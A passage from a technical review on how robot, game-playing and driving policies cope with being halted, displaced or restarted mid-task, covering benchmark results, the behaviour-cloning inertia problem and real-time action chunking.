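| GR-1 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 56.6 | −9.9 | −13.1 | +3.2 |
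| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.2 | 45.2 | 47.5 | −9.7 | −12.0 | +2.3 |
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 | −4.4 | −6.7 | +2.3 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 | −6.1 | −7.6 | +1.5 |
| Mean | 69.9 | 60.5 | 63.0 | −6.9 | −9.3 | +2.4 |

All ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points in total. For each one, the changed world alone caused a larger loss than this total, and encountering the change in mid-motion offset part of that loss.

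### When earlier progress helps

The average combines two groups of changes that differ in how much their timing matters. Some changes affect only what the robot sees: a shifted camera, corrupted images, new lighting, new colours or distracting objects. These reduce performance by 5.4 points less when they occur in mid-motion than when they are present from the start of the instruction (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). Other changes physically move an object, block the path or disturb the arm itself. Pakdamansavoji detected no effect of timing for these. The estimate was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9, so they may still reduce performance slightly more in mid-motion. The difference between the two groups, 6.0 points, was the main planned test. It is clear for the ten policies together, but was statistically significant for only four of them individually.

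One pair of runs with FLOWER illustrates the advantage of a later change. When the images became corrupted in mid-motion, the arm was already at the light switch and turned the light off within 15 steps. In the early-change run, it had not done so after 100 steps and failed. In a smaller test of three policies, corrupted images lowered scores by 6 to 15 points when the corruption began with the instruction, but by at most 3 points when it began after the gripper had touched the object. Part of that difference may arise because a late change leaves fewer steps to complete with a bad view.

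Progress towards a block helps much less once the block has moved. The gripper usually turned towards the new position within a few steps, in failed runs as well as successful ones. It passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs, so it was fairly rare for the arm to follow a stale plan and close its gripper where the block used to be. In most failed runs, the policy changed course but could not complete the task from where it was.

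Changing the instruction in mid-motion did more harm. Policies completed the new task 9.4 percentage points less often than when they were given it from the start, although this comes from only 230 runs and no single policy's result was statistically significant. Policies rarely carried on with the old task, which they completed in only 4 of the 38 failed runs.

### When the arm itself is displaced

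Pakdamansavoji also pushed the arm five or ten centimetres sideways while it was moving. This lowered success by an average of 4.2 points, or 5.6 points counting only the cases in which the push took place. The timing of the push again made no detectable difference.

The simulator carries out the push by setting the joints to a new posture with zero velocity, so these runs are the closest in either benchmark to an arm that has slipped during a halt and restarts from rest. The displacement is much larger than a sag of a few millimetres, yet most runs succeeded. The exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues proved possible evidently did not dominate here. The comparison is loose because these pushes were horizontal, whereas a sagging arm moves down towards the table and whatever is on it.

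An arm that loses power might also drop what it is holding. In CALVIN-MAX, releasing a block while the arm was carrying it lowered performance by 4.9 points in the cases where this happened, but there were only 11 to 26 such cases per policy.

### Discarding the queue and rewinding the arm

When the view changes in mid-motion, a policy could benefit from queued actions it planned while the view was clear, or from the position its arm has already reached. Pakdamansavoji separated these possibilities with two diagnostic runs. One discards the queue when the view changes. The other also returns the arm to its posture at the start of the instruction and resets the policy's memory, but does not undo changes to the world.

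The ten policies scored between 3.0 and 20.4 points lower when rewound than when they continued in place. Six of them execute several actions per image and so have a queue to discard. For these six, the table splits the loss into the part from discarding the queue and the part from also rewinding the arm and the memory. The last two columns compare the rewound run with the early-change run. All figures are in percentage points and cover only changes to what the robot sees.

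| Policy | Total loss from rewinding | From discarding the queue | From rewinding arm and memory | Rewound minus early change | The same with equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FLOWER | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| MoDE | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| UniVLA | 9.2 | 2.1 | 7.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| π0.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 20.4 | 5.1 | 15.3 | −12.4 | −1.3 |

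X-VLA executes 20 actions before it takes another image, and most of its advantage from earlier progress came from the actions still in its queue, so it would lose most of that advantage if a controller cleared the queue at every restart. For FLOWER, MoDE and UniVLA, the advantage depended more on the arm's position and the contents of memory. These splits are rough, because they are only a few points wide, about as much as results varied between three separately trained copies of MoDE. The four policies that plan again at every step also did 4.0 to 8.1 points better without the rewind, so the advantage does not require a queue.

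The simplest explanation for the harm is that a rewind throws away progress, so the arm has to approach the object again, this time with the bad view. If that explained all the harm, rewound runs should succeed as often as early-change runs, in which the policy also carries out the entire instruction in the changed world. Pakdamansavoji decided in advance to treat the two success rates as equal if they differed by no more than three points, including the margin of error. Only MoDE, X-VLA and Seer-Large met this standard.

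The comparison is not quite fair to the rewound run, which has less time. An early-change run has all 360 steps. If the change comes at step 50, the arm goes back to the start but the clock isn't reset, so the rewound run has only 310 steps left. The typical shortfall was between 28 and 66 steps, depending on the policy. To correct for this, Pakdamansavoji counted an early-change run as a failure if it needed more steps than the rewound run had. The gap for 3D Diffuser Actor, a policy that usually has a 1,200-step limit, then shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3. For every policy except UniVLA, the remaining gap was at most 1.8 points. Pakdamansavoji added this check after the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests, but lost time seems to explain most of the gap that lost progress did not. An operator who rewinds a robot could avoid the loss of time by also restarting the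 clock, unless the task has a real deadline.

These results do not show that rewinding is always harmful. Pakdamansavoji did not rewind an arm that was touching an object, and a rewind may still help a robot that is stuck. In a smaller test of three policies with physical changes, neither discarding the queue nor then rewinding the arm had a detectable effect.

### The cost to the next instruction

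A policy that completes the interrupted instruction may still be more likely to fail on later ones. Pakdamansavoji selected the cases in which a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, then compared success on the next instruction. Success was 5.0 to 16.8 points lower after the change, depending on the policy. The odds of failure were also about 1.7 times as high on each later instruction in the chain.

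When all three runs completed the affected instruction, policies completed the next one in 85.5% of unchanged runs, 78.0% of early-change runs and 77.5% of mid-motion runs, so the timing of the change made almost no difference. Stale memories are also an unlikely cause of the drop, because CALVIN resets the policy's memory at the start of every instruction. The most likely reason is that most of the changes last to the end of the chain, so the policy has to cope with the same bad view or misplaced object again. One successful step after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the robot will complete the rest of the task.

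### Why the two benchmarks report different losses

Policies lost 11 to 26 points in LIBERO-MAX and 4 to 10 in CALVIN-MAX. The losses were smaller in CALVIN-MAX partly because the change took place less often, in only 45 to 81% of a policy's cases, compared with at least 87.7% of each policy's runs in LIBERO-MAX. A policy may fail before the change is due, or the simulator may find no valid place to put an object, and both benchmarks still count such cases. The smaller losses therefore do not mean that CALVIN's policies are more robust.

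X-VLA was tested in both benchmarks, with a separate version trained for each. In CALVIN-MAX it lost 8.6 points overall, and the change took place in 74.7% of its cases. The other cases contribute no loss, so the loss in the cases with a change was 8.6 / 0.747 ≈ 11.5 points. This is still less than half of the 24.9 points X-VLA lost in LIBERO-MAX, so other differences between the benchmarks must matter too.

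CALVIN-MAX scores one short instruction, while LIBERO-MAX scores a whole task. The changes also differ in size, and CALVIN-MAX more often failed to apply the physical changes, so they count for less in its average. The starting points differ as well, because LIBERO-MAX takes its tasks from two earlier benchmarks that had already altered conditions such as the camera view or the robot's initial state. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that reported success rates on standard tests exceed 95%, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that policies failed almost completely under several of its alterations. A policy in LIBERO-MAX may therefore be performing poorly before the mid-task change. This could make it easier to disrupt, but if it already fails a task, its score on that task cannot fall further.

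### Simulated time stands still

CALVIN-MAX's null control is a replay in which nothing changes, and 283 of 293 runs matched the original at every simulated step. The other ten diverged because the software recalculates contacts between objects after each change, even an empty one. Without that recalculation, they matched too. Replay noise therefore can't explain losses of several points. But no simulated time passes during the control, so the arm keeps its speed, whereas after a real pause it would have to start from rest.

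In these simulations, the world also stands still while the policy computes. In one test, Pakdamansavoji had FLOWER make a new plan every two steps and compare it with its queued actions. The runs took about five times as long, yet FLOWER completed an average of 4.550 instructions per chain, compared with 4.545 without the extra planning. During that extra time, a real robot would have stood still or continued its old actions, and a moving basket like the one in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have kept moving. Neither benchmark includes a halt of several minutes, in which an arm could sag, its motors could cool and several things around it could change at once.

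The advantage of being mid-motion might be smaller after a real halt. In CALVIN-MAX it came from a combination of queued actions, memory, and the arm's speed and position. A halt stops the arm, and a cautiously designed controller would discard the queued actions. The arm may keep its position, but neither benchmark measured how much position alone helps.

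## Reinforcement-learning agents started from states they did not reach

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, and as its policy improves, it increasingly repeats the actions that earn rewards. Most of its later experience therefore comes from the states those actions lead to. If someone moves a robot across the room during a halt, it may resume from a place it could have reached during training but rarely visited.

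Since at least 2015, researchers have tested trained agents by starting them from states that a person or another agent had reached. None of these studies paused an agent and then resumed it, so they test how agents act from unfamiliar states but not how a halt affects them.

An agent trained on a narrow set of states can also learn a misleading pattern from them. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes an agent that trains only on the states along its best route, where a background colour happens to coincide with a particular correct action. The agent may learn to rely on the colour, and it will then probably choose wrongly in other reachable states where the pattern doesn't hold.

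### Atari games continued from a person's position

The best-known test of this kind uses old Atari video games. DQN, an agent from the mid-2010s, has a neural network that estimates Q(s, a) from the last four images and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that an agent could memorize a sequence of actions if every game began from the same point. The usual precaution was to begin each game with up to 30 "do nothing" actions, which changes the starting position only a little.

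Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a harder test called human starts. For each of 49 games, they picked 100 random moments from a human professional's play. The agent took over at each moment and played until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the time the professional had already played. Only points the agent scored itself counted. On their scale, 0% is the score of an agent that acts at random from the same moments, and 100% is the professional's score.

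The table gives median scores over the 49 games. Gorila is a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues trained on many machines at once. During training, DQN uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it, which favours actions whose value it has overestimated. Double DQN instead picks the action with the current network and values it with an older copy.

| Agent | Ordinary starts | Human starts |
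|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% |

DQN lost about half of its median score, while Double DQN lost 23% and Gorila 19%. Nair and colleagues suggest that Gorila lost less because its 100 parallel copies had visited more states. Double DQN's advantage may come from its more accurate estimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues used fitted curves to show that a flexible curve can match every sampled state exactly and still be badly wrong between them. They also showed that taking the highest of several such estimates gives a value that is too high. Their retuned Double DQN reached a median of 116.7% from human starts, so a low score from these starts is not inevitable.

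The two columns are hard to compare directly. Games with ordinary starts lasted at most five minutes, and a position from the middle of a professional's game may be harder than the opening. The human baseline also changed. In the game Assault, DQN scored almost the same number of points in both tests, 3,359 and 3,332, but its percentage rose from 246% to 685% because the professional scored much lower in the second test.

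The loss is clear in other games. In Zaxxon, DQN's score fell from 4,977 points to 831 with human starts, although it had more time to play. According to the raw scores that Nair and colleagues list, DQN did worse than random play in seven games with human starts and in none with ordinary starts.

### States off the usual path in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguished states that an agent could reach but normally doesn't from states that no sequence of actions from the normal start could produce. They studied one game, Amidar, in which a player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points for each line segment it completes. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. Witty and colleagues built their own copy of the game so they could alter its state directly, and trained an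 improved version of DQN to play it.

They produced off-path states in three ways, each at nine points between step 100 and step 900 of a game:

- Human starts: the agent took over from one of four people, who had each played 30 games.
- Agent swaps: the agent took over from an agent with a different network or training schedule.
- Random actions: the agent played normally, took 10 or 20 random actions, then went back to its own policy.

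Swapping agents is a handover, but the random-action test is closer to a brief override because the same agent plays before and after the random actions.

Witty and colleagues show the losses from off-path states only in a chart, without giving numbers. They do give the approximate size of one drop, for a state that the agent could never have reached. When they filled in a single line segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell about tenfold, even though the change had brought it slightly closer to completing the level. A person who does part of a robot's job during a halt could create a similar state. The agent also did very badly when the player started in a random place. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment. Games that began from unreachable states were consistently shorter than those that continued from off-path ones.

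The agent's estimates of future reward did not predict these failures. They were too high in both kinds of unfamiliar state, although in ordinary play their errors were small and centred on zero. A state's distance from the training states, measured in the network's last layer, was a better predictor, because the agent did worst in the states furthest away. Developers could in principle check that distance before letting a policy resume.

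At least part of the loss came from narrow experience rather than the difficulty of the positions. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent when both started from positions human players had reached. Witty and colleagues also found that training until the score stopped improving slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states. Both results come from one game and an older type of agent, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are today.

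### When memory is stale or empty

DQN's only memory is its last four images, so we can learn little from human starts about policies that remember more. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) addresses a related problem in R2D2, an Atari-playing agent with recurrent memory. R2D2 learns from short stretches of recorded play, typically 80 steps long, that begin at arbitrary points in a game, so its network needs an initial memory state for each stretch.

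The simplest choice is to set the memory to zero. This pairs a mid-game image with an empty memory, as happens when a policy restarts mid-task with its memory cleared. The alternative is to store the agent's memory with the recorded images. Stored memory goes stale during training because an older version of the network produced it, and the current version may respond differently to the same numbers. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) still lists this staleness as a weakness of the method.

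Kapturowski and colleagues measured the damage by its effect on the network's Q-values. Let z be the memory stored at a given step, and ẑ the memory that the network has at the same step when it replays the stretch from a zero or stored start. The mismatch is then:

ΔQ = ‖Q(ẑ) − Q(z)‖ / |max Q(ẑ)|

The numerator is the overall difference between the two sets of Q-values, and dividing by the largest Q-value makes the results comparable across games. Zero starts produced a much larger mismatch than stored ones. The gap narrowed as the network processed more images, but zero starts still produced a larger mismatch towards the end of each stretch.

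To reduce the mismatch, Kapturowski and colleagues used burn-in, in which the network first runs through some of the recorded observations, for example 20 steps, to rebuild its memory, and then learns only from the steps that follow. Burn-in alone reduced the mismatch early in the stretch but had little effect by the end. Combining it with stored memory worked best. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination to train simulated robots, with 80-step stretches and a 20-step burn-in.

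These findings concern training, but they apply fairly directly to a restart. If the policy's parameters have not changed during the halt, its saved memory is not stale in R2D2's sense, even if the scene has changed. If developers install a new version of the policy during the halt, the saved memory comes from an older network, which is the problem Kapturowski and colleagues studied. Clearing the memory avoids this problem, but the policy then begins from a zero state, which did worse in their tests. A reset also did worse for Conrad and colleagues' drone.

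A controller could also apply burn-in at a restart, if it has kept the recent observations. It would set the memory to zero, feed the recorded observations through the network without executing any actions, and then let the policy act. If the network always updates its memory in the same way and the record goes back to the start of the task, this rebuilds the memory exactly. A shorter record leaves out earlier information, such as which cupboard the robot has already searched. Burn-in also can't correct a memory that became wrong during the halt, such as the position of a mug that somebody has moved.

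How long a wrong memory lasts depends on the policy. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and simple video games, then let each policy attempt the same task repeatedly, carrying its memory over between attempts. After a few attempts, the memory settled into a repeating loop. When the researchers disturbed either the memory or the environment, the policy briefly left the loop and then returned to it.

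Li and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that differed only by a tiny disturbance at one step. They calculated λ, the average of log(δₖ₊₁/δₖ), where δₖ is the distance between the two runs k steps after the disturbance. A negative λ means that the runs move back together. Trained policies consistently had negative values, whereas untrained networks had positive ones. If λ were −0.1, about 14% of the original difference would remain after 20 steps and 0.03% after 80.

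This is encouraging for a policy that repeats a familiar job, such as moving identical boxes. It is less informative about a policy halted during its first attempt at a new task, before its memory has settled. Clearing the memory completely is also much more disruptive than a tiny disturbance. Because different tasks had different loops, a policy with an empty memory might first have to identify its task again.

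Engwegen and colleagues came closer to testing a cleared memory when they held a simulated robot's memory at zero for the first 100 steps of a run. The robot moved poorly during those steps, but its reward returned to the usual level afterwards. Because the run had just started, the robot had no earlier progress to forget. A temporary loss of skill could also matter more mid-task, when the robot might be carrying something or standing next to a person.

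### Recent tests of unfamiliar starting states

Research from 2025 and 2026 treats the starting state more explicitly, though it rarely addresses restarts. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) classify a change in starting states as its own kind of distribution shift, separate from changes in how the agent observes the world, how its actions are carried out, how the world responds and what earns a reward. They found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the kind of change, and warn that success under one kind is not evidence of success under another. A single halt can cause several of these changes at once, for example if a robot's arm sags and someone bumps its camera.

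*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) defines robustness as how well an agent performs from a separate set of starting states, broader than the task's own. For *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers ran an earlier version of the agent 100 times in each simulated building, noted every room it entered, and then placed the further-trained agent at ten random positions in each of those rooms. Succeeding from a new position often required a substantially different strategy from the one that worked from the original start.

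In a stricter test, *RAD* (2025) deleted every recorded run that entered one corner of a maze, trained agents on the rest, and started them in that corner. The paper's method, which looks up promising states in the recorded data and steers towards them, did better than the alternatives, though there is no theoretical guarantee in such a case.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) ran a similar test on a real robot picking up and placing objects. It compared three ways of training π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which all worked about equally well from familiar starting poses. From poses outside the training range, the version trained only on real demonstrations did much worse. The version also trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator had the smallest drop in performance. The test resembles a restart after a halt has displaced the arm, but the policy was only starting the task, so it had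 no half-finished work and no memory from before the displacement.

### Walking robots that fall and carry on

Very little published work covers walking policies that an operator halts and later restarts. The nearest research is on humanoid robots that fall over, get up and continue with their previous command. It shows that training on a task can leave out the states from which a policy must resume it. *ReLoco* (2026) found that a policy trained only to follow speed commands followed them well but failed tests of getting up. A policy trained on both skills got a 64.5-kilogram humanoid back on its feet from any fallen posture, and the robot then resumed walking as commanded.

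Recovery can be quick when training includes it. In simulations for *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a humanoid recovered from about 98% of the falls that researchers caused, took 1.5 seconds on average to stand up, and then returned to its commanded speed. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) builds recovery into training by starting about 15% of its simulated robots in random poses.

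When a humanoid copying a recorded human movement falls, the recording may continue while the robot lies on the floor. *StableMimic* (2026) warns that a fallen robot that chases a movement it can no longer perform may make fast, sweeping motions that endanger people nearby. An operator's halt could have the same effect if the recording continues while the robot stands still, because on release the robot would try to catch up with a pose far from its own. Pausing the recording along with the robot would avoid this.

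A policy that recovers well from falls may still resume poorly after a halt. A robot that falls usually keeps its power, and its policy receives observations throughout, so the policy's memory covers the fall. After an emergency stop, the policy may have to resume from a new posture with a gap in its observations.

*HWC-Loco* (2025) describes a setup closer to a halt followed by a return of control. When a humanoid robot risks losing its balance, a separate recovery policy takes over from the walking policy and later returns control to it. Isolated switches had little effect on the robot's stability. However, the system can switch up to 100 times a second, so the walking policy may regain control while the robot is still moving and close to the state it was in when the recovery policy took over.

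*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* trains a stopping policy from states that a different policy produced. In each training run, the other policy walked the simulated robot at up to three metres per second, and the stopping policy took over at a random moment within the first second. The stopping policy also worked when it took over from a policy that copies human movements, although it had not trained on that policy's states. The experiments examine how well the robot stops, but do not show whether the original policy could start again from the posture in which the robot comes to rest.

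## Imitation-learned cars and robots that stop, pause or are taken over

A car driving through a town has to stop repeatedly for red lights, pedestrians and queues, then set off again. Cars trained by behaviour cloning sometimes stop correctly and then never move off. No operator has halted these cars, but every policy resumed after a halt must also start moving from rest in the middle of a task.

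Several teams have measured how the much shorter pauses between action chunks affect physical robot arms. In a few other trials, people moved objects while a robot was working.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this failure the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of an automated driver that had access to the exact position of everything in the simulated town. At each step, the policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and predicted the steering, throttle and brake. In the recordings, a stopped car was nearly always still stopped a moment later. The policy could therefore fit most of this data by learning that low speed means no acceleration, regardless of the traffic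 light.

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the simulator records ten frames per second. About 300 frames show a stationary car with no throttle, and perhaps ten show the throttle pressed before the car has noticeably sped up. Codevilla and colleagues trained their policies to minimize the absolute difference between predicted and recorded commands, and the best single prediction under that measure is the median. If the policy relied only on speed, its best prediction at a standstill would therefore be zero throttle, which matches 97% of the 310 frames but would keep the car stopped indefinitely.

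Once the car has stopped, the error sustains itself. The policy applies no throttle, so the speed stays at zero and the policy receives the same input at the next step.

Training on more data made the problem worse in the hardest test. The table compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of recordings. A timeout means the car did not reach its destination within the time limit, including cases where it stopped and never moved again.

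| Roads and conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Empty, new town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Empty, new town and weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Regular traffic, new town | 49.7% | 49.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Regular traffic, new town and weather | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

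Timeouts rose sharply only when both the town and the weather were new, and fell when only the town was new. Random variation in training may also explain part of the jump from 4% to 42%. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their random training seed, and found that one crashed more often while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in its way.

The general trend is better supported. The researchers separately counted only the runs in which the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before the time limit. The share of runs that failed this way grew with the amount of training data. For one set of policies, the researchers averaged the result over four training runs.

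The policy trained on 100 hours stopped more, but it was not more cautious at traffic lights. On empty roads in the new town and weather, it crossed on red 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on 10 hours. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the recordings. These all came from one town, so the additional hours mostly repeated common situations, such as waiting. The researchers occasionally disturbed the demonstrator's steering so that the recordings would show how to recover after drifting off course, but they did not make the demonstrator stop for no reason, which would have shown the policy how to set off again.

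### Causal confusion and copied actions

Codevilla and colleagues describe the inertia problem as causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the demonstrations but isn't the reason for it. The demonstrator stays still because the light is red, and the low speed is a result of that decision. Both the red light and the low speed predict zero throttle, so the policy may not be able to learn from recordings of good driving alone which one is the reason for staying still.

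Spencer and colleagues instead attribute a closely related problem, policies repeating their last action, to distribution shift. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Developers can change the policy's inputs or add training signals if it has picked the wrong cue, or use DAgger to cover its own needless stops if those were missing from training.

Hiding the speed from the policy is not a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues argue that a policy that sees one image and no speed cannot learn when to accelerate or brake. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) tested a policy that receives the car's speed along with the steering, throttle and brake values it chose at the previous step. When they replaced these inputs with random numbers, success in regular traffic and new weather fell from 88%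 to 46%.

The same inputs let the policy copy its own past behavior, and after an operator's halt they could look like those of a car that is about to stay stopped. Cultrera and colleagues made the policy rely less on the inputs' exact values by adding random noise to them during training. In new weather, this raised the success rate from 72% to 88% in regular traffic and from 36% to 52% in dense traffic, but made no difference on empty roads.

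### Remedies for the inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues also trained their network to predict the car's current speed from the image alone. To do this, the part that processes images has to learn visual signs of how fast a car would be going, such as free space ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The part that chooses the throttle uses the same image features, so it depends less on the measured speed.

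In a new town and new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. It did not eliminate the problem, because the policy that timed out in 42% of its runs already had speed prediction.

Cultrera and colleagues addressed the reasons for stopping more directly, with a network whose first stage predicts whether the demonstrator was stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The second stage uses this prediction to choose the driving commands. They report that in new weather on empty roads, failures due to inertia fell from 40% with a single-stage version to 8% with the full network. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also says the single-stage version succeeded in 72% of runs in those conditions, so at most 28% could have failed. Timeouts, which the paper counts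 separately, fell from 20% to 4%, also a fivefold reduction.

Inertia was most common on empty roads, and Cultrera and colleagues suggest that moving traffic helps a stuck car by changing its camera image. When the car in front pulls away, the policy receives a new image and may choose a different action. On an empty road, only the traffic light changes. A robot arm restarted in front of a table where nothing moves would get even less change in its images.

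Some apparent inertia may be a failure of vision. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 runs in which their improved policy still got stuck at traffic lights. They took the part of the image the network weighted most and searched the training data for the parts it represented most similarly. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light, and in another 18% they contained a pedestrian crossing the road. This suggests that teaching such a policy to set off from rest might not be enough, though it does not prove that the network treated the green light as red.

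A car can also avoid inertia by driving too aggressively. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that using more throttle keeps cars from getting stuck but causes more collisions. A car that always drives at the same speed cannot get stuck, but it hits the most cars. They therefore judge policies by the sum of the two failure rates.

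Samsami and colleagues compress a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 numbers and keep only the two whose past values help to predict the demonstrator's speed. A small network uses the last three values of each to predict how fast the car should go, and a controller applies the throttle or brake to reach that speed. Only the controller receives the measured speed, so the network cannot directly use the fact that the car is stationary to predict that it should stay stationary. They report that this method reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. Their selection test identifies true causes only if the 128 numbers include everything that influences the speed, which is hard to guarantee outside a simulator.

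All of these studies used simulated cars and networks that are small by current standards, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a current driving system would get stuck. The mechanism is more general, because it requires only demonstrations with long waits and a policy that can detect when it is stationary.

### Idle frames in robot demonstrations

Demonstrations by people steering a robot arm can contain the same pattern. An idle frame is a recorded moment when the demonstrator sends no movement command, for example while deciding how to grasp a mug. If the demonstrator hesitates above the mug for two seconds and the system records 50 frames per second, the recording holds 100 almost identical images. The next command is to stay still for the first 99 images and to move for the last one.

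A policy without memory will never leave this position if it always takes the demonstrator's most common action. If it instead chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did, it has a 1% chance of moving at each step, so it will wait two seconds on average and more than four seconds about 13% of the time.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces the problem. If the robot executes 25 actions from each chunk, any chunk that begins within the last 25 idle frames includes the start of the movement. The policy then has a 25% chance of starting to move during each chunk.

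Developers can also delete idle frames before training, so that every image of an arm above a mug is paired with a movement. However, this removes useful pauses, such as waiting for a cup to fill. Deleting too many frames also removes those in which an arm starts moving from rest, which are the closest examples in the data to a restart after a halt. Keeping the last idle frame before each movement would preserve those examples without the long wait.

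Whether a halted arm resembles an idle frame depends on what the policy observes. If the policy receives only the current image and joint angles, an arm at rest halfway to a mug may look the same as one moving through that point, so a pause alone would change little in what the policy observes. A policy that receives the arm's speed or remembers recent images can tell the two apart, so it can learn to stay still.

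### Pauses between action chunks

When a robot stops to compute each chunk of actions, its motion differs from the demonstrations, in which the arm usually moves from one action to the next without pausing. Black and colleagues' real-time chunking avoids these pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

The hard part is joining the chunks. Suppose an arm is moving over an obstacle when the policy produces a new chunk that goes under it. Either route would work, but switching between them halfway requires a sudden acceleration unlike anything in the demonstrations. Averaging the two chunks makes the switch smoother but can produce a path that is worse than either.

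If computing a new chunk takes δ seconds and the robot needs an action every Δt seconds, the robot will execute d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋ more actions from the old chunk before the new one is ready. Real-time chunking keeps these d actions unchanged at the start of the new chunk and has the policy fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

The method works with policies that begin with random noise and refine it into a chunk over several steps. At each step, it pulls the draft towards the old chunk. Let H be the prediction horizon and s the execution horizon. The strength of the pull on action i, counting from zero, is:

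- 1, if i < d
- c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), if d ≤ i < H − s, where c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)
- 0, if i ≥ H − s

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, for example, the first six actions get the full strength of 1. The strength falls from 0.88 for the seventh action to less than 0.01 for the twenty-fifth, and the last 25 actions are unconstrained. The robot's immediate movements therefore follow its old plan, while later ones can respond to the new image. Developers can add this method to an existing policy without retraining it.

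### Tests with added delays

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot controlled by π0.5. They compared it with a baseline in which the robot executed 25 actions over half a second, then held its position while the computer worked. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They ran each method ten times per task and delay setting, for 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time.

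The baseline took about 90 milliseconds to compute and send a chunk. Black and colleagues added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds to simulate a larger model or a more distant server. By these figures, the baseline would have stood still about 15% of the time with no added delay, 28% with 100 milliseconds added and 37% with 200.

Real-time chunking completed more of the task per unit of time at every delay, and the difference was statistically significant for both added delays. The baseline's performance fell steadily as the delay grew, while real-time chunking's did not fall. Two other methods, which averaged overlapping chunks, could not run with either added delay because the arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

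Lost time explains only part of the difference. When Black and colleagues measured progress by the number of actions executed, which leaves out the pauses, real-time chunking still finished sooner. The robot made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. In most tasks the baseline often reached a similar final score, because it could try again until time ran out. In the match-striking task, where the robot could not keep retrying, real-time chunking also had a large advantage in the final score.

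This is some of the best evidence from physical robots that stopping and starting can itself cause errors, but the methods differ in more than their pauses. Real-time chunking also fits each chunk to the one before, while the baseline may switch to a different plan after every pause. On the other hand, the baseline computed each chunk from an image taken while the robot was standing still. Real-time chunking did better even though, with the longest delay, the robot was acting on images about 320 milliseconds old when a new chunk took over.

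The method assumes that the robot will execute the frozen actions, and an operator's halt would break that assumption. If a safety controller blocks those actions while the software still counts them as executed, the next chunk will continue from a movement that never happened. Clearing the old chunk at the restart would prevent this but would also remove the continuity that the method is meant to provide.

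### Robots that run out of actions

A robot that computes chunks in advance can still pause if it uses up its actions too quickly. *When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured these pauses on a real robot picking up and placing objects. All the policies used real-time chunking, and each ran for 50 trials. When the robot executed five actions per chunk, it spent an average of 2.11 seconds per successful trial without a new action. With 20 actions per chunk, this fell to 0.40 seconds, and the success rate rose from 36% to 48%.

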